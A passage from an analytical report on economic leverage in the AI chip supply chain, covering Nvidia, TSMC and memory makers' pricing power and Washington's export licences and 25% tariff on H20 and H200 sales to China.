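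If Washington goes to the firms in the second industry instead, it can threaten only their $2 billion. But each firm decides alone, knowing that the rival's technology will be worth less once the others have abandoned it. If that lower value is only $1.5 billion for the whole industry at full use, no single firm would give up the American input to keep the technology. The firms then drop it, and Washington has more power left for other demands than if it had threatened the government, which would have counted the full $6 billion. If the lower value is $4 billion, however, the threat to the firms is too weak to make them drop the technology entirely, and Washington may do better by threatening the government.

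A hegemon should therefore target firms when it has a strong hold over the firms whose behavior it wants to change, or when it can play them off against one another. It should target the government when its best threats would hurt other industries. The case for targeting the government gets stronger the more the hegemon cares about keeping the rival's technology out.

ASML fits this model badly, even though it is the opening example. In the model, each industry consists of many small firms, and their home government does nothing to protect them in advance. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so Washington cannot use a competitor to put pressure on it. That removes one of the main reasons to target the firm, although a direct threat could still work because ASML depends on American technology.

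### A worked example

Under the participation constraint, the most a state can demand as a levy on exports is the firm's profit with permission to export minus its profit without it. The levy rates in this example are those Washington set for Nvidia's H20 and H200, and the other figures are invented.

If an American firm could make a profit of $6 billion by selling $10 billion worth of chips to China, or $4 billion by selling the same chips elsewhere, permission to sell to China would be worth $2 billion, or 20% of the sales. The firm would accept a 15% levy, which would cost $1.5 billion and leave it with $4.5 billion. If the levy were 25%, it would cost $2.5 billion and leave only $3.5 billion, so the firm would refuse and sell the chips elsewhere.

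| Situation (invented figures) | Profit with permission | Profit without it | Most the state can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion (20% of sales) |
| A shortage makes other buyers pay more | $6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion (5%) |
| China forbids the purchases | $4 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| The state also threatens $1 billion of the firm's other profits | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion (30%) |

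In a shortage, the firm would turn down even the 15% levy. How much the state can take depends less on the firm's total profit than on how much more it would earn by selling to Chinese buyers than to others. If Chinese buyers raised their offers as much as everyone else, that gap would stay the same and the state could still take $2 billion.

The shortage weakens the state's power to direct the firm but not its power to block the firm's chip sales to China. A complete ban now costs the firm $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion, so the firm has less reason to fight it. A shortage should therefore help a government that wants to keep chips out of China and hurt one that wants money from chip exports.

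If Beijing forbids the purchases, the firm sells elsewhere whether or not it has a licence, so Washington's permission is worth nothing. Beijing could then make its own demands in return for lifting the ban. The two governments together can't take more than $2 billion from the firm, so if Washington has already taken $1.5 billion, Beijing can take at most $0.5 billion.

A firm is in a much weaker position if it has designed its chips for China and nobody else wants them. If it has already spent $4 billion making them, it loses that money unless the state permits the sale, so the state could in principle take the entire $10 billion in revenue.

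These figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if the state could make the firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two had equal bargaining power, they might split the $2 billion, which would mean a levy of 10%.

### What the model leaves out

Because firms and governments deal with each other repeatedly, a firm might refuse a levy it could afford if it expects a higher one next year, and a government might carry out a threat that hurts its own economy so that others believe the next one. Targets also prepare for future threats by finding other suppliers, which is why Clayton and colleagues argue that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own demands. A state that took the full $2 billion every year would give the firm a strong reason to develop other markets.

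The example also assumes that the state sets the levy and the firm accepts or rejects it. In practice the firm can lobby. A firm facing a $1.5 billion levy gains from any campaign that removes it for less. Clayton and colleagues' basic model has no lobbying, but they sketch a version in which companies offer a government contributions that depend on its policy. A low levy might therefore mean that the state had little to threaten the firm with, or that the firm had influenced the officials who set the rate.

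Officials rarely know exactly what a firm's alternatives are worth. Suppose that in the example they think $4 billion and $5.5 billion are equally likely. The firm would accept a demand for $0.5 billion in either case. It would accept a demand for $2 billion only if its alternatives were worth $4 billion, but that demand would still bring in more on average, $1 billion. Officials who care only about revenue would therefore choose it, and half the time there would be no sale. With perfect information, neither side would let a profitable deal fail, so a refusal may show only that the officials guessed wrong. The firm knows its own order book and has an interest in making its alternatives look good.

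Finally, the state in the model has a single set of aims. Frieden doubts that anyone can reliably work out what a government wants from abroad, because its statements and actions are partly tactical and different groups within a country define national security differently. He also argues that pressure has to affect whoever is blocking a concession. For example, if a country's army opposes the concession, threatening to withhold civilian aid may achieve nothing, but threatening to withhold military aid might work.

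When a firm wants a licence, one official may want revenue from the sale, another may want to keep the chips out of China, and a third may want a new factory announced before an election. The firm needs to satisfy only those who can grant or block the licence, and what they want may be worth much less to the country than the $2 billion the state could have taken.

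## What can Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers do with scarcity on their own?

More than two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers headquartered in the United States, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Most of those sales need no export licence, so the terms Nvidia can demand depend mainly on how badly the customer wants chips. In 2026 customers wanted more than Nvidia could deliver. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year, but that supply would limit growth to about 70%, according to the transcript in FactSet's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

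If Nvidia sells 100 racks of chips this year, those forecasts imply that customers would want 200 next year and Nvidia would have 170. It could then turn away buyers who account for 15% of demand and still sell everything. A supplier that refuses a large order normally loses the revenue, but in a shortage another buyer takes the chips, and the refused customer may wait months for more. Nvidia can therefore threaten to withhold chips at very little cost, as long as it threatens one customer at a time.

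### Why customers stay with Nvidia

Part of Nvidia's hold on its customers comes from software. In 2006 it released CUDA, a free toolkit that lets ordinary programmers run calculations on graphics chips. Nvidia and outside developers then used it to build libraries of ready-made code for the operations AI models repeat most often, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. AI labs write programs that rely on these libraries and tune those programs to run fast on Nvidia's hardware. To switch to another chip, a lab has to replace the libraries, retune its programs and check that training runs lasting weeks still work. AMD sold similar hardware for years but lost the AI market because the labs had already written their programs for CUDA and trained their students on it.

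Rewriting CUDA software for another chip costs about the same whether a company owns a thousand chips or a million, but the savings from a cheaper chip grow with every chip it buys. If the rewriting cost $300 million and each chip saved $3,000 (both figures are invented), a company would need to buy 100,000 chips to break even. Amazon and Google, which both design their own chips, buy far more than that, but most banks and carmakers never will. CUDA therefore locks in small customers much more than large ones.

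Nearly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers). These customers spent $47.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while the hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Kress said that these customers had "no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

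In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) argues that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, and was never the silicon itself. Huang's resignation in November, which the board reversed within two weeks, was a small test of this claim. With Kress temporarily in charge, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. But customers had placed many of the orders behind that forecast before Huang left, so it is weak evidence of how Nvidia would do without him in the long run.

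Nvidia's software advantage may also shrink. Kress said that AI tools were making Nvidia's engineers more productive. The same tools should make it cheaper for customers to rewrite their programs for other companies' chips.

### How Nvidia chooses and finances its customers

Nvidia doesn't publish the order in which it fills orders, but its investments show which customers it wants more of. It has backed neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. Kress expected the capacity of Nvidia's neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

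Nvidia worries about customers designing their own chips, so it benefits from selling to neoclouds, which are mostly too small to do so. Each chip sold to a neocloud also leaves one fewer for the hyperscalers, some of which now rent Nvidia's chips from its smaller customers. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists this renting among the reasons for the neocloud segment's growth. But a hyperscaler may rent because it lacks electricity or a finished building, so it is hard to tell how much of the renting results from Nvidia's choices about whom to supply.

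Many neoclouds can't borrow enough to build data centres. Lenders typically want one tenant to commit to a whole data centre for years, and a young company may not have such a tenant. Nvidia has started promising to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it. With that income guaranteed, lenders finance the building and the neocloud buys Nvidia's chips. On top of the chip sale, Nvidia takes a share of the neocloud's rental revenue above the guaranteed minimum. By late July, Nvidia had committed $36 billion to agreements with AI clouds.

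Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs. Its largest commitment supports OpenAI, which will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres at a campus in Ohio for 20 years. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the land, power and building costs there. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centres open, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions.

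Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 72% gross margin, close to its forecast for next year, gross profit on the first generation alone would exceed the guarantee.

OpenAI was then developing its own chip, Jalapeño, which it claimed was better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The agreement largely keeps Jalapeño out of a very large site for two decades. This is the clearest case of Nvidia directing a customer, since it got a promise not to use a rival product. But OpenAI received credit in exchange that it could not easily have raised alone, and it can still install its own chips elsewhere. Nvidia obtained the promise through the financial strength it had gained from the chokepoint, without having to threaten anyone's deliveries.

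Such deals also make Nvidia dependent on the companies it finances. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, Nvidia could owe billions, so Nvidia has a strong reason to keep OpenAI supplied and solvent. Nvidia expects labs it supports this way to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year.

### How TSMC rations its factories

TSMC sells two scarce things, processed wafers and advanced packaging, and is raising the price of wafers. In July, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that base prices for advanced chips would rise by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers who wanted more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered would pay another 10% to 15%.

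The reported surcharge gives customers a reason to order early and in bulk. It suits Nvidia, which commits to purchases years ahead, better than a start-up that can't predict its sales. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, attributed the increases to the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a TSMC spokesperson calling the decision "not opportunistic". Higher costs could well explain the base increase, but they explain the surcharge less well, because the last wafer in a large order doesn't obviously cost 10% more to make than the first.

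TSMC's customers seem to have accepted the new terms, since TechNews reported that the price talks were already over. In November, some also faced possible prepayment, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Prepayment gives TSMC money for new factories and makes it costly for customers to leave.

Packaging prices may rise next. TSMC was considering a 20% increase for CoWoS, the process that joins processors to their memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The wait for new packaging equipment had stretched to eight months, so TSMC couldn't quickly add enough capacity to end the shortage even if it wanted to.

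TSMC could probably charge Nvidia much more. Nvidia spends about 25 cents of every dollar of revenue on making its products. Even if half of that went to TSMC, a 25% price rise would cost Nvidia only about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Nvidia also has no other factory that could take over production of its most advanced chips within a few years.

One likely reason for TSMC's restraint is that very high prices would encourage Nvidia, AMD and Apple to help Intel or Samsung catch up. For now, its rivals may raise their prices too. Li (2026) noted in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that the increases could give Intel and others more freedom to adjust their own. TSMC also makes chips for competing companies, which all have to show it their designs. If it began favouring customers for reasons other than the size and timing of their orders, the others would have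 a stronger incentive to pay for an alternative.

### The memory shortage

AI companies' demand for memory has made nearly all memory expensive. Ordinary memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) begin production in the same kinds of factory, and HBM uses much more silicon per unit of storage. ABC News reports that manufacturers have moved production towards AI components, which has reduced supplies for consumer electronics and raised prices. New factories take years to build, and the Korean firms' existing plants in China depend on US permits.

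Nvidia is paying more as well. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would be larger still in the next year. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October. It expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter, and a slight recovery once its own price increases take effect. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, a fall of about 3.3 percentage points amounts to more than $4 billion in one quarter, most of which probably goes to the memory makers.

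Nvidia has signed purchase agreements to secure its supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory, and reached $390 billion in October. About $267 billion of the July total falls due by January 2029. The agreements oblige Nvidia to keep buying even if its customers' demand weakens. Nvidia hasn't said how far they fix prices. If they fix only quantities, Nvidia also bears the risk of further price increases.

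SK Hynix's profits are now close to Nvidia's. Its 2025 revenue was $68.7 billion, or about $17 billion a quarter, according to Siegel's *Chokepoints, Tollbooths, and the Complexity of the Sovereign Semiconductor Industry*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times the year-earlier figure, which suggests roughly $70 billion. At the company's 80% operating margin, its operating profit would be around $55 billion, while Nvidia made $77.5 billion. Samsung and Micron sell into the same shortage, so the three memory makers together probably earn more than Nvidia.

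Only a small part of this comes from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside AI processors. Bernstein estimates SK Hynix's third-quarter HBM sales at $7.6 billion, which would be about a ninth of its revenue. The rest comes mostly from other memory, which buyers of servers, phones and laptops now compete for. Even Nvidia reported weaker consumer PC sales because memory prices had made computers more expensive.

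SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can raise prices without agreeing to do so, because each knows that the others have little memory to spare. But any one of them is replaceable, so they would have to act together to force a customer to do anything besides pay more, and such an agreement would normally be illegal. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million.

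### Who keeps the money

Huang estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $60 billion and that Nvidia could receive about $40 billion of it, for the processors and most of the equipment that connects them. In the Hopper generation of 2022 to 2024, Nvidia's potential revenue was only about $18 billion per gigawatt, because it sold fewer of the parts and those it sold were cheaper. The table divides the $60 billion using Nvidia's forecast margin of about 72%.

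| Who receives it | Amount per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as gross profit | $29 billion | 48% |
| Nvidia's suppliers, including TSMC and the memory makers | $11 billion | 19% |
| Everyone else, including builders and makers of power and cooling equipment | $20 billion | 33% |

Nvidia therefore keeps by far the largest share of what its customers spend on AI servers, more than $2.50 for every dollar that goes to all its suppliers combined. This estimate assumes that customers buy everything they can from Nvidia and that Nvidia earns its average margin on all of it.

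The companies rank differently by profit margin. Nvidia's operating margin was 67% in the October quarter, below SK Hynix's 80%. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, on revenue of $121.9 billion. Micron's gross margin was only about 40% in the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Many past memory shortages ended in gluts, and memory makers' margins fell as quickly as they had risen. Nvidia's and TSMC's advantages are more durable, because a competitor would need better technology as well as more factories.

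### What holds the firms back

Nvidia's largest customers are also its most serious competitors. Bloomberg estimates that its largest buyers are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, all of which design their own AI chips. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia didn't name them, and a direct customer is often a manufacturer that assembles servers for another company. In a shortage Nvidia could withstand losing one buyer of that size but not all three, and punishing one would push the others to develop their own chips faster.

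Custom chips have so far improved the buyers' bargaining position, but the buyers still depend on Nvidia. In August Amazon agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia processors by mid-2028, although it has its own chips. Huang argues that many custom chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's can handle every stage of developing and running a model in any data centre. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Google has trained its leading models on its own chips for years. During a shortage, the more serious limit is that customers who leave Nvidia must still wait for TSMC's factories and the same scarce memory.

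Competition law restricts firms in ways that it doesn't restrict states. A government can openly threaten to cut off a company that deals with its rival, but Nvidia would invite an antitrust case if it told a customer that buying AMD's chips would delay its next delivery. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, which designs the basic architecture of most phone processors, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. China also has an antitrust case against Nvidia. Nvidia has now agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the deal gives competition authorities another reason to examine Nvidia's hold on software.

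Shareholders also limit what the firms can do with their position. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter, but its market value has fallen by more than $2 trillion since its peak that month. Investors expect it to sell every chip it can to customers who will pay. A chief executive who gave up sales to win a political argument would struggle to justify that to them.

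Finally, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers can all hurt one another. If SK Hynix held back its memory, TSMC would have finished processors that it couldn't package and Nvidia would have nothing to ship. But SK Hynix would lose business to Samsung and Micron, and might need years to win it back. Because all these firms gain so much from continued production, they have mostly bargained over prices and quantities.

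### Is this leverage or only profit?

There are few documented cases of a supplier changing a customer's behaviour by moving it up or down the queue. Such cases may be underreported, because delivery schedules are private and a customer that fears for its next delivery has good reason to keep quiet. Some of Nvidia's customers may also be avoiding its competitors without ever having been threatened.

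The evidence is much better that scarcity changes the terms on which customers buy. TSMC's customers accept surcharges, and Nvidia has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars years ahead. This is leverage, because the buyers have done things they would otherwise have avoided, but nearly all of it makes the suppliers richer or their sales more certain. OpenAI's promise to fill its Ohio site with Nvidia's equipment goes further because it limits which technology a customer can use, though it still concerns only chips.

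Nvidia can still affect the course of AI without demanding anything. Kress said the leading labs' growth was limited by computing power rather than by technology or demand. If that is right, a lab that receives its chips six months before its rivals can train a larger model or serve more customers than they can. Nvidia helps determine which lab gets that lead through its decisions about deliveries and credit. This is closer to Strange's structural power, which changes the options open to others, than to coercion.

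Nvidia's leverage over its customers depends on the shortage, which it expects to last at least until January 2028, but its obligations will last longer. Its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to buy parts and pay for data centres it had guaranteed, and it could no longer turn away a large customer without losing much revenue. Microsoft or Amazon could then expect to negotiate lower prices.

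## How did export licences give Washington a hold on Nvidia's sales?

Nvidia can sell to its American customers without a licence, but since October 2022 it has needed permission from BIS to sell its best chips to China. In late 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call. Over four years Washington has banned chip sales to China, allowed them again and demanded a share of the proceeds, while Nvidia has kept designing new chips that the latest rules allowed.

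### Chips that fit under the limit

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for Nvidia's two leading AI processors, the A100 and the H100. Export rules set numerical limits so that companies can tell which products need a licence. The 2022 rule covered chips that calculated very fast and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. This exchange speed matters because the processors that train a large model must constantly share results.

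Chip designers can also use published limits as a guide to what to build. Nvidia made versions of the two processors for China, the A800 and H800, with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second but most of their calculating power intact. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

A year later BIS dropped the limit on links and focused on computing performance. Its main measure, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score either way. BIS also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies getting around the rule by combining many small chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too.

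Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023. It could perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 was an H100 with fewer computing cores, but it had fast high-bandwidth memory. A chip running a trained AI model spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so the H20 was much better at this work than its score suggested.

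BIS took about a year to close the first gap and 17 months to close the second, and Nvidia's sales in the meantime were legal. Washington limited what Nvidia could sell in these years, but only loosely. Chinese customers got worse chips than American ones, as intended, but still better chips than officials wanted, judging by how BIS kept tightening the rules.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 partner countries, limited how much computing power each company could send to most other countries, and kept a presumption of denial for licences to China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months.

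### How a ban became a price

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Few buyers outside China wanted the H20, a weakened version of the H100, so Nvidia had little to bargain with.

Nvidia's main alternative was to design another chip. In May it said it would modify the H20 further and develop the B30, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation that used ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. But a new design could not recover the money already spent on the H20.

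In August BIS licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in return for 15% of the proceeds. That was a low share given how weak Nvidia's position was. Washington may have wanted the sales to go ahead, or Nvidia's lobbying may have brought the share down.

The share turned out to be worth very little. Beijing discouraged purchases, and the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion, according to the transcript of *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

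The H200 deal followed that December, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Washington was ready to license the H200, a standard Nvidia product, in return for raising the government's share to 25%. The chip's processing score is more than six times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked eight months earlier.

### What a licence requires

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse applications for such chips. Now they review applications case by case for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the conditions for sales to China:

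- The chip's performance is within the rule's limits. The applicant reports its processing score, memory, link speed and power use, and explains any changes to its specifications.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chip before export.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau stays below half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- The United States has enough of the chip, and the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
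- The sale doesn't break the rules on military and other restricted users, and no prohibited party can use the chips remotely.
- The buyer screens its own customers, secures its site and identifies remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that sells AI services makes extra commitments, including not to transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without disclosing it.

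The requirement to explain changed specifications should make it harder to repeat what Nvidia did with the H800. An official who judges each application can object to a design that technically meets every limit.

The condition on American supply is hard for any exporter to meet. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Every H200 for China therefore probably takes up capacity that Nvidia could have used for a Blackwell chip.

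CNAS concludes that the safeguards are almost entirely unenforceable, which is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants to keep chips away from the Chinese military. The conditions can still hurt Nvidia, because if no exporter can clearly show that it meets a condition, officials always have grounds to refuse a licence. They can also be lenient, since the administration is free to change the rule or approve exports above the cap.

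The cap on sales to China is fairly precise. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so the cap would allow it to sell 850,000 to China. With AMD's chips included, the limit is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the computing power of the chips CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap is unlikely to rise much, because it depends on sales to American customers, who have moved on to newer chips.

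### How the Treasury collects 25%

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Probably for that reason, the Trump administration collects its share as a tariff on imports, which means that the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. The process has five steps:

1. BIS licenses a sale to a Chinese customer.
2. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
3. The seller ships them to the United States for the laboratory test.
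4. The importer pays a tariff of 25% of their value.
5. The seller sends the tested chips on to China, where the authorities decide whether to let them in.

BIS said the test would verify a chip's "performance and security", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The test also brings the chips through American customs, which collects $25 million on a $100 million shipment before it leaves for China. If the value at import is lower than the final sale price, the government receives less than 25% of that price.

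Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. It also applies only to chips in two narrow performance bands. The first covers processing scores of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory speeds of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, and the second covers scores of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory speeds of 5,800 to 6,200. CNAS found that the H200 and the MI325X are the only chips that fall within these bands and also qualify for the easier licensing. Washington chose the 2026 bands to fit those two chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit Washington's limits.

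BIS can also license weaker chips, such as the H100, but the tariff's narrow bands exclude them. A government that wants revenue therefore has a reason to approve stronger chips over weaker ones, even though export controls are meant to restrict the stronger ones. CNAS assumed that officials would approve only chips subject to the 25% tariff, but estimated that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if they approved every type the rule allows.

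### What the licences produced

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The number of chips became public in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records. Nvidia and AMD had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

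The approved number is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, which suggests the cap had some effect. The comparison is inexact because the committee counted individual chips, while CNAS converted AMD's chips into H200 equivalents. The restrictions on buyers seem to have been looser. BIS approved exports to Alibaba and Tencent even though the US Department of War designates both as Chinese military companies.

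In July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity of these chips had shipped. The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the number BIS had approved.

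The table compares the two deals. It assumes that Washington collected its full share of each quarter's sales.

| Deal | Quarter ending | Licensed sales | Washington's share | Sales as part of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 at 15% | October 2025 | About $50 million | About $7.5 million | 0.1% |
| H200 at 25% | October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About $600 million | 2% |

Washington may have collected more than this from the H200, because the tariff is due before the chips reach China. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If those chips came through the United States under licence, someone has already paid the tariff on them.

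Nvidia also kept selling less powerful chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. The cards' combined list price is over $35 billion, more than 14 times the quarter's licensed sales, and they should be weak enough to fall well outside the tariff's two bands. The orders may not become sales, and Beijing effectively blacklisted an earlier Nvidia graphics card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. But if Nvidia can fill them, Washington will collect nothing from the company's best route into China.

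### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

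Beijing's restrictions explain why sales stayed small, but they explain less well why Nvidia stopped altogether, since several Chinese companies had been receiving chips and wanted more. Politics in Washington probably played a part. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales after revelations that he had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang later testified that he had not believed she was one. If this scrutiny was the reason, Nvidia gave up approved sales without BIS having to revoke a licence.

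The shortage of chips also meant that Nvidia would lose little revenue if its sales to China stopped. In August it had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the October quarter, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres. Its actual revenue was $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion from China, so it would have beaten the forecast even without those sales.

### Could Washington make the sales happen?

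Washington could stop legal sales of any chip it chose to control. Nvidia designed around the rules but didn't openly defy them. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate in December, that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully".

Washington could also demand a share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia understandably agreed to 15% for a chip that few others wanted. Its acceptance of 25% for the H200 during a shortage is more surprising. It probably agreed because Chinese buyers were willing to pay more. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

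Nvidia would have to raise its price by a third to earn the same amount per chip after a 25% levy. A Chinese company facing those unofficial prices might well accept the increase. Nvidia's customers may therefore bear much of the levy, which would make it weaker evidence of Washington's power over Nvidia than the rate suggests.

But Washington couldn't make the sales happen. Each sale needed a licence from BIS, a willing seller and Beijing's approval, and Washington controlled only the licence. It could have cut the tariff to make the deal more attractive to Nvidia, but even a zero tariff would not have got the chips through Chinese customs.

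How much this failure matters depends on what officials wanted. Beijing helped those who wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, but it limited the dependence on American technology that others hoped to preserve among Chinese companies. Officials who wanted revenue got perhaps $600 million in a quarter, which is trivial for the US government.

Washington's permission may be worth more to Nvidia in countries whose governments want the chips. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. These five governments are much less likely than Beijing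 to reject Nvidia's chips, so a licence is more likely to lead to a sale. But while the shortage lasts, Nvidia can send the chips to American customers instead, which limits what Washington can ask for in return for a licence.

Washington changed course more than Nvidia did over the period. It blocked the H20, released it four months later and then licensed the much stronger H200, while Nvidia consistently tried to sell China the best chips the rules allowed. Nvidia got much of what it wanted on paper, but the H200 licences brought in only about 2% of its revenue in their best quarter, and Nvidia then stopped using them.

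## How far does Nvidia shape the rules that bind it?

In April 2025, the month Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, Jensen Huang told senior Chinese officials that Nvidia would "unswervingly serve the Chinese market". In May he called American export controls "a failure". By August Washington was licensing the H20 again. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, the Congressional Research Service concluded in the December 2026 edition of its report on chip controls that Huang's advocacy and direct talks with Trump appear to have played a role in the reversal.

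That judgement is cautious, but it goes further than the Congressional Research Service's own earlier account, from September 2025, which described the reversal without explaining it. A footnote in that account cited a *Financial Times* article whose headline said the licences came "after CEO Meets Trump".

### Huang's access to Trump

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Huang also met Trump at the White House before the administration first agreed, in July 2025, to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. In May 2026 he was a late addition to Trump's trip to China, boarding Air Force One in Alaska. A partisan report on the Senate Banking Committee's website says that Huang spent much of 2025 lobbying Trump. It links the H200 approvals, which could be worth up to $26 billion, to a private meeting between the two men and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

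YAC News, a small outlet, reported in *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) that the donation was a pledge of $25 million and that Trump's accounts traded Nvidia shares while he was approving the company's sales to China. The federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to presidents.

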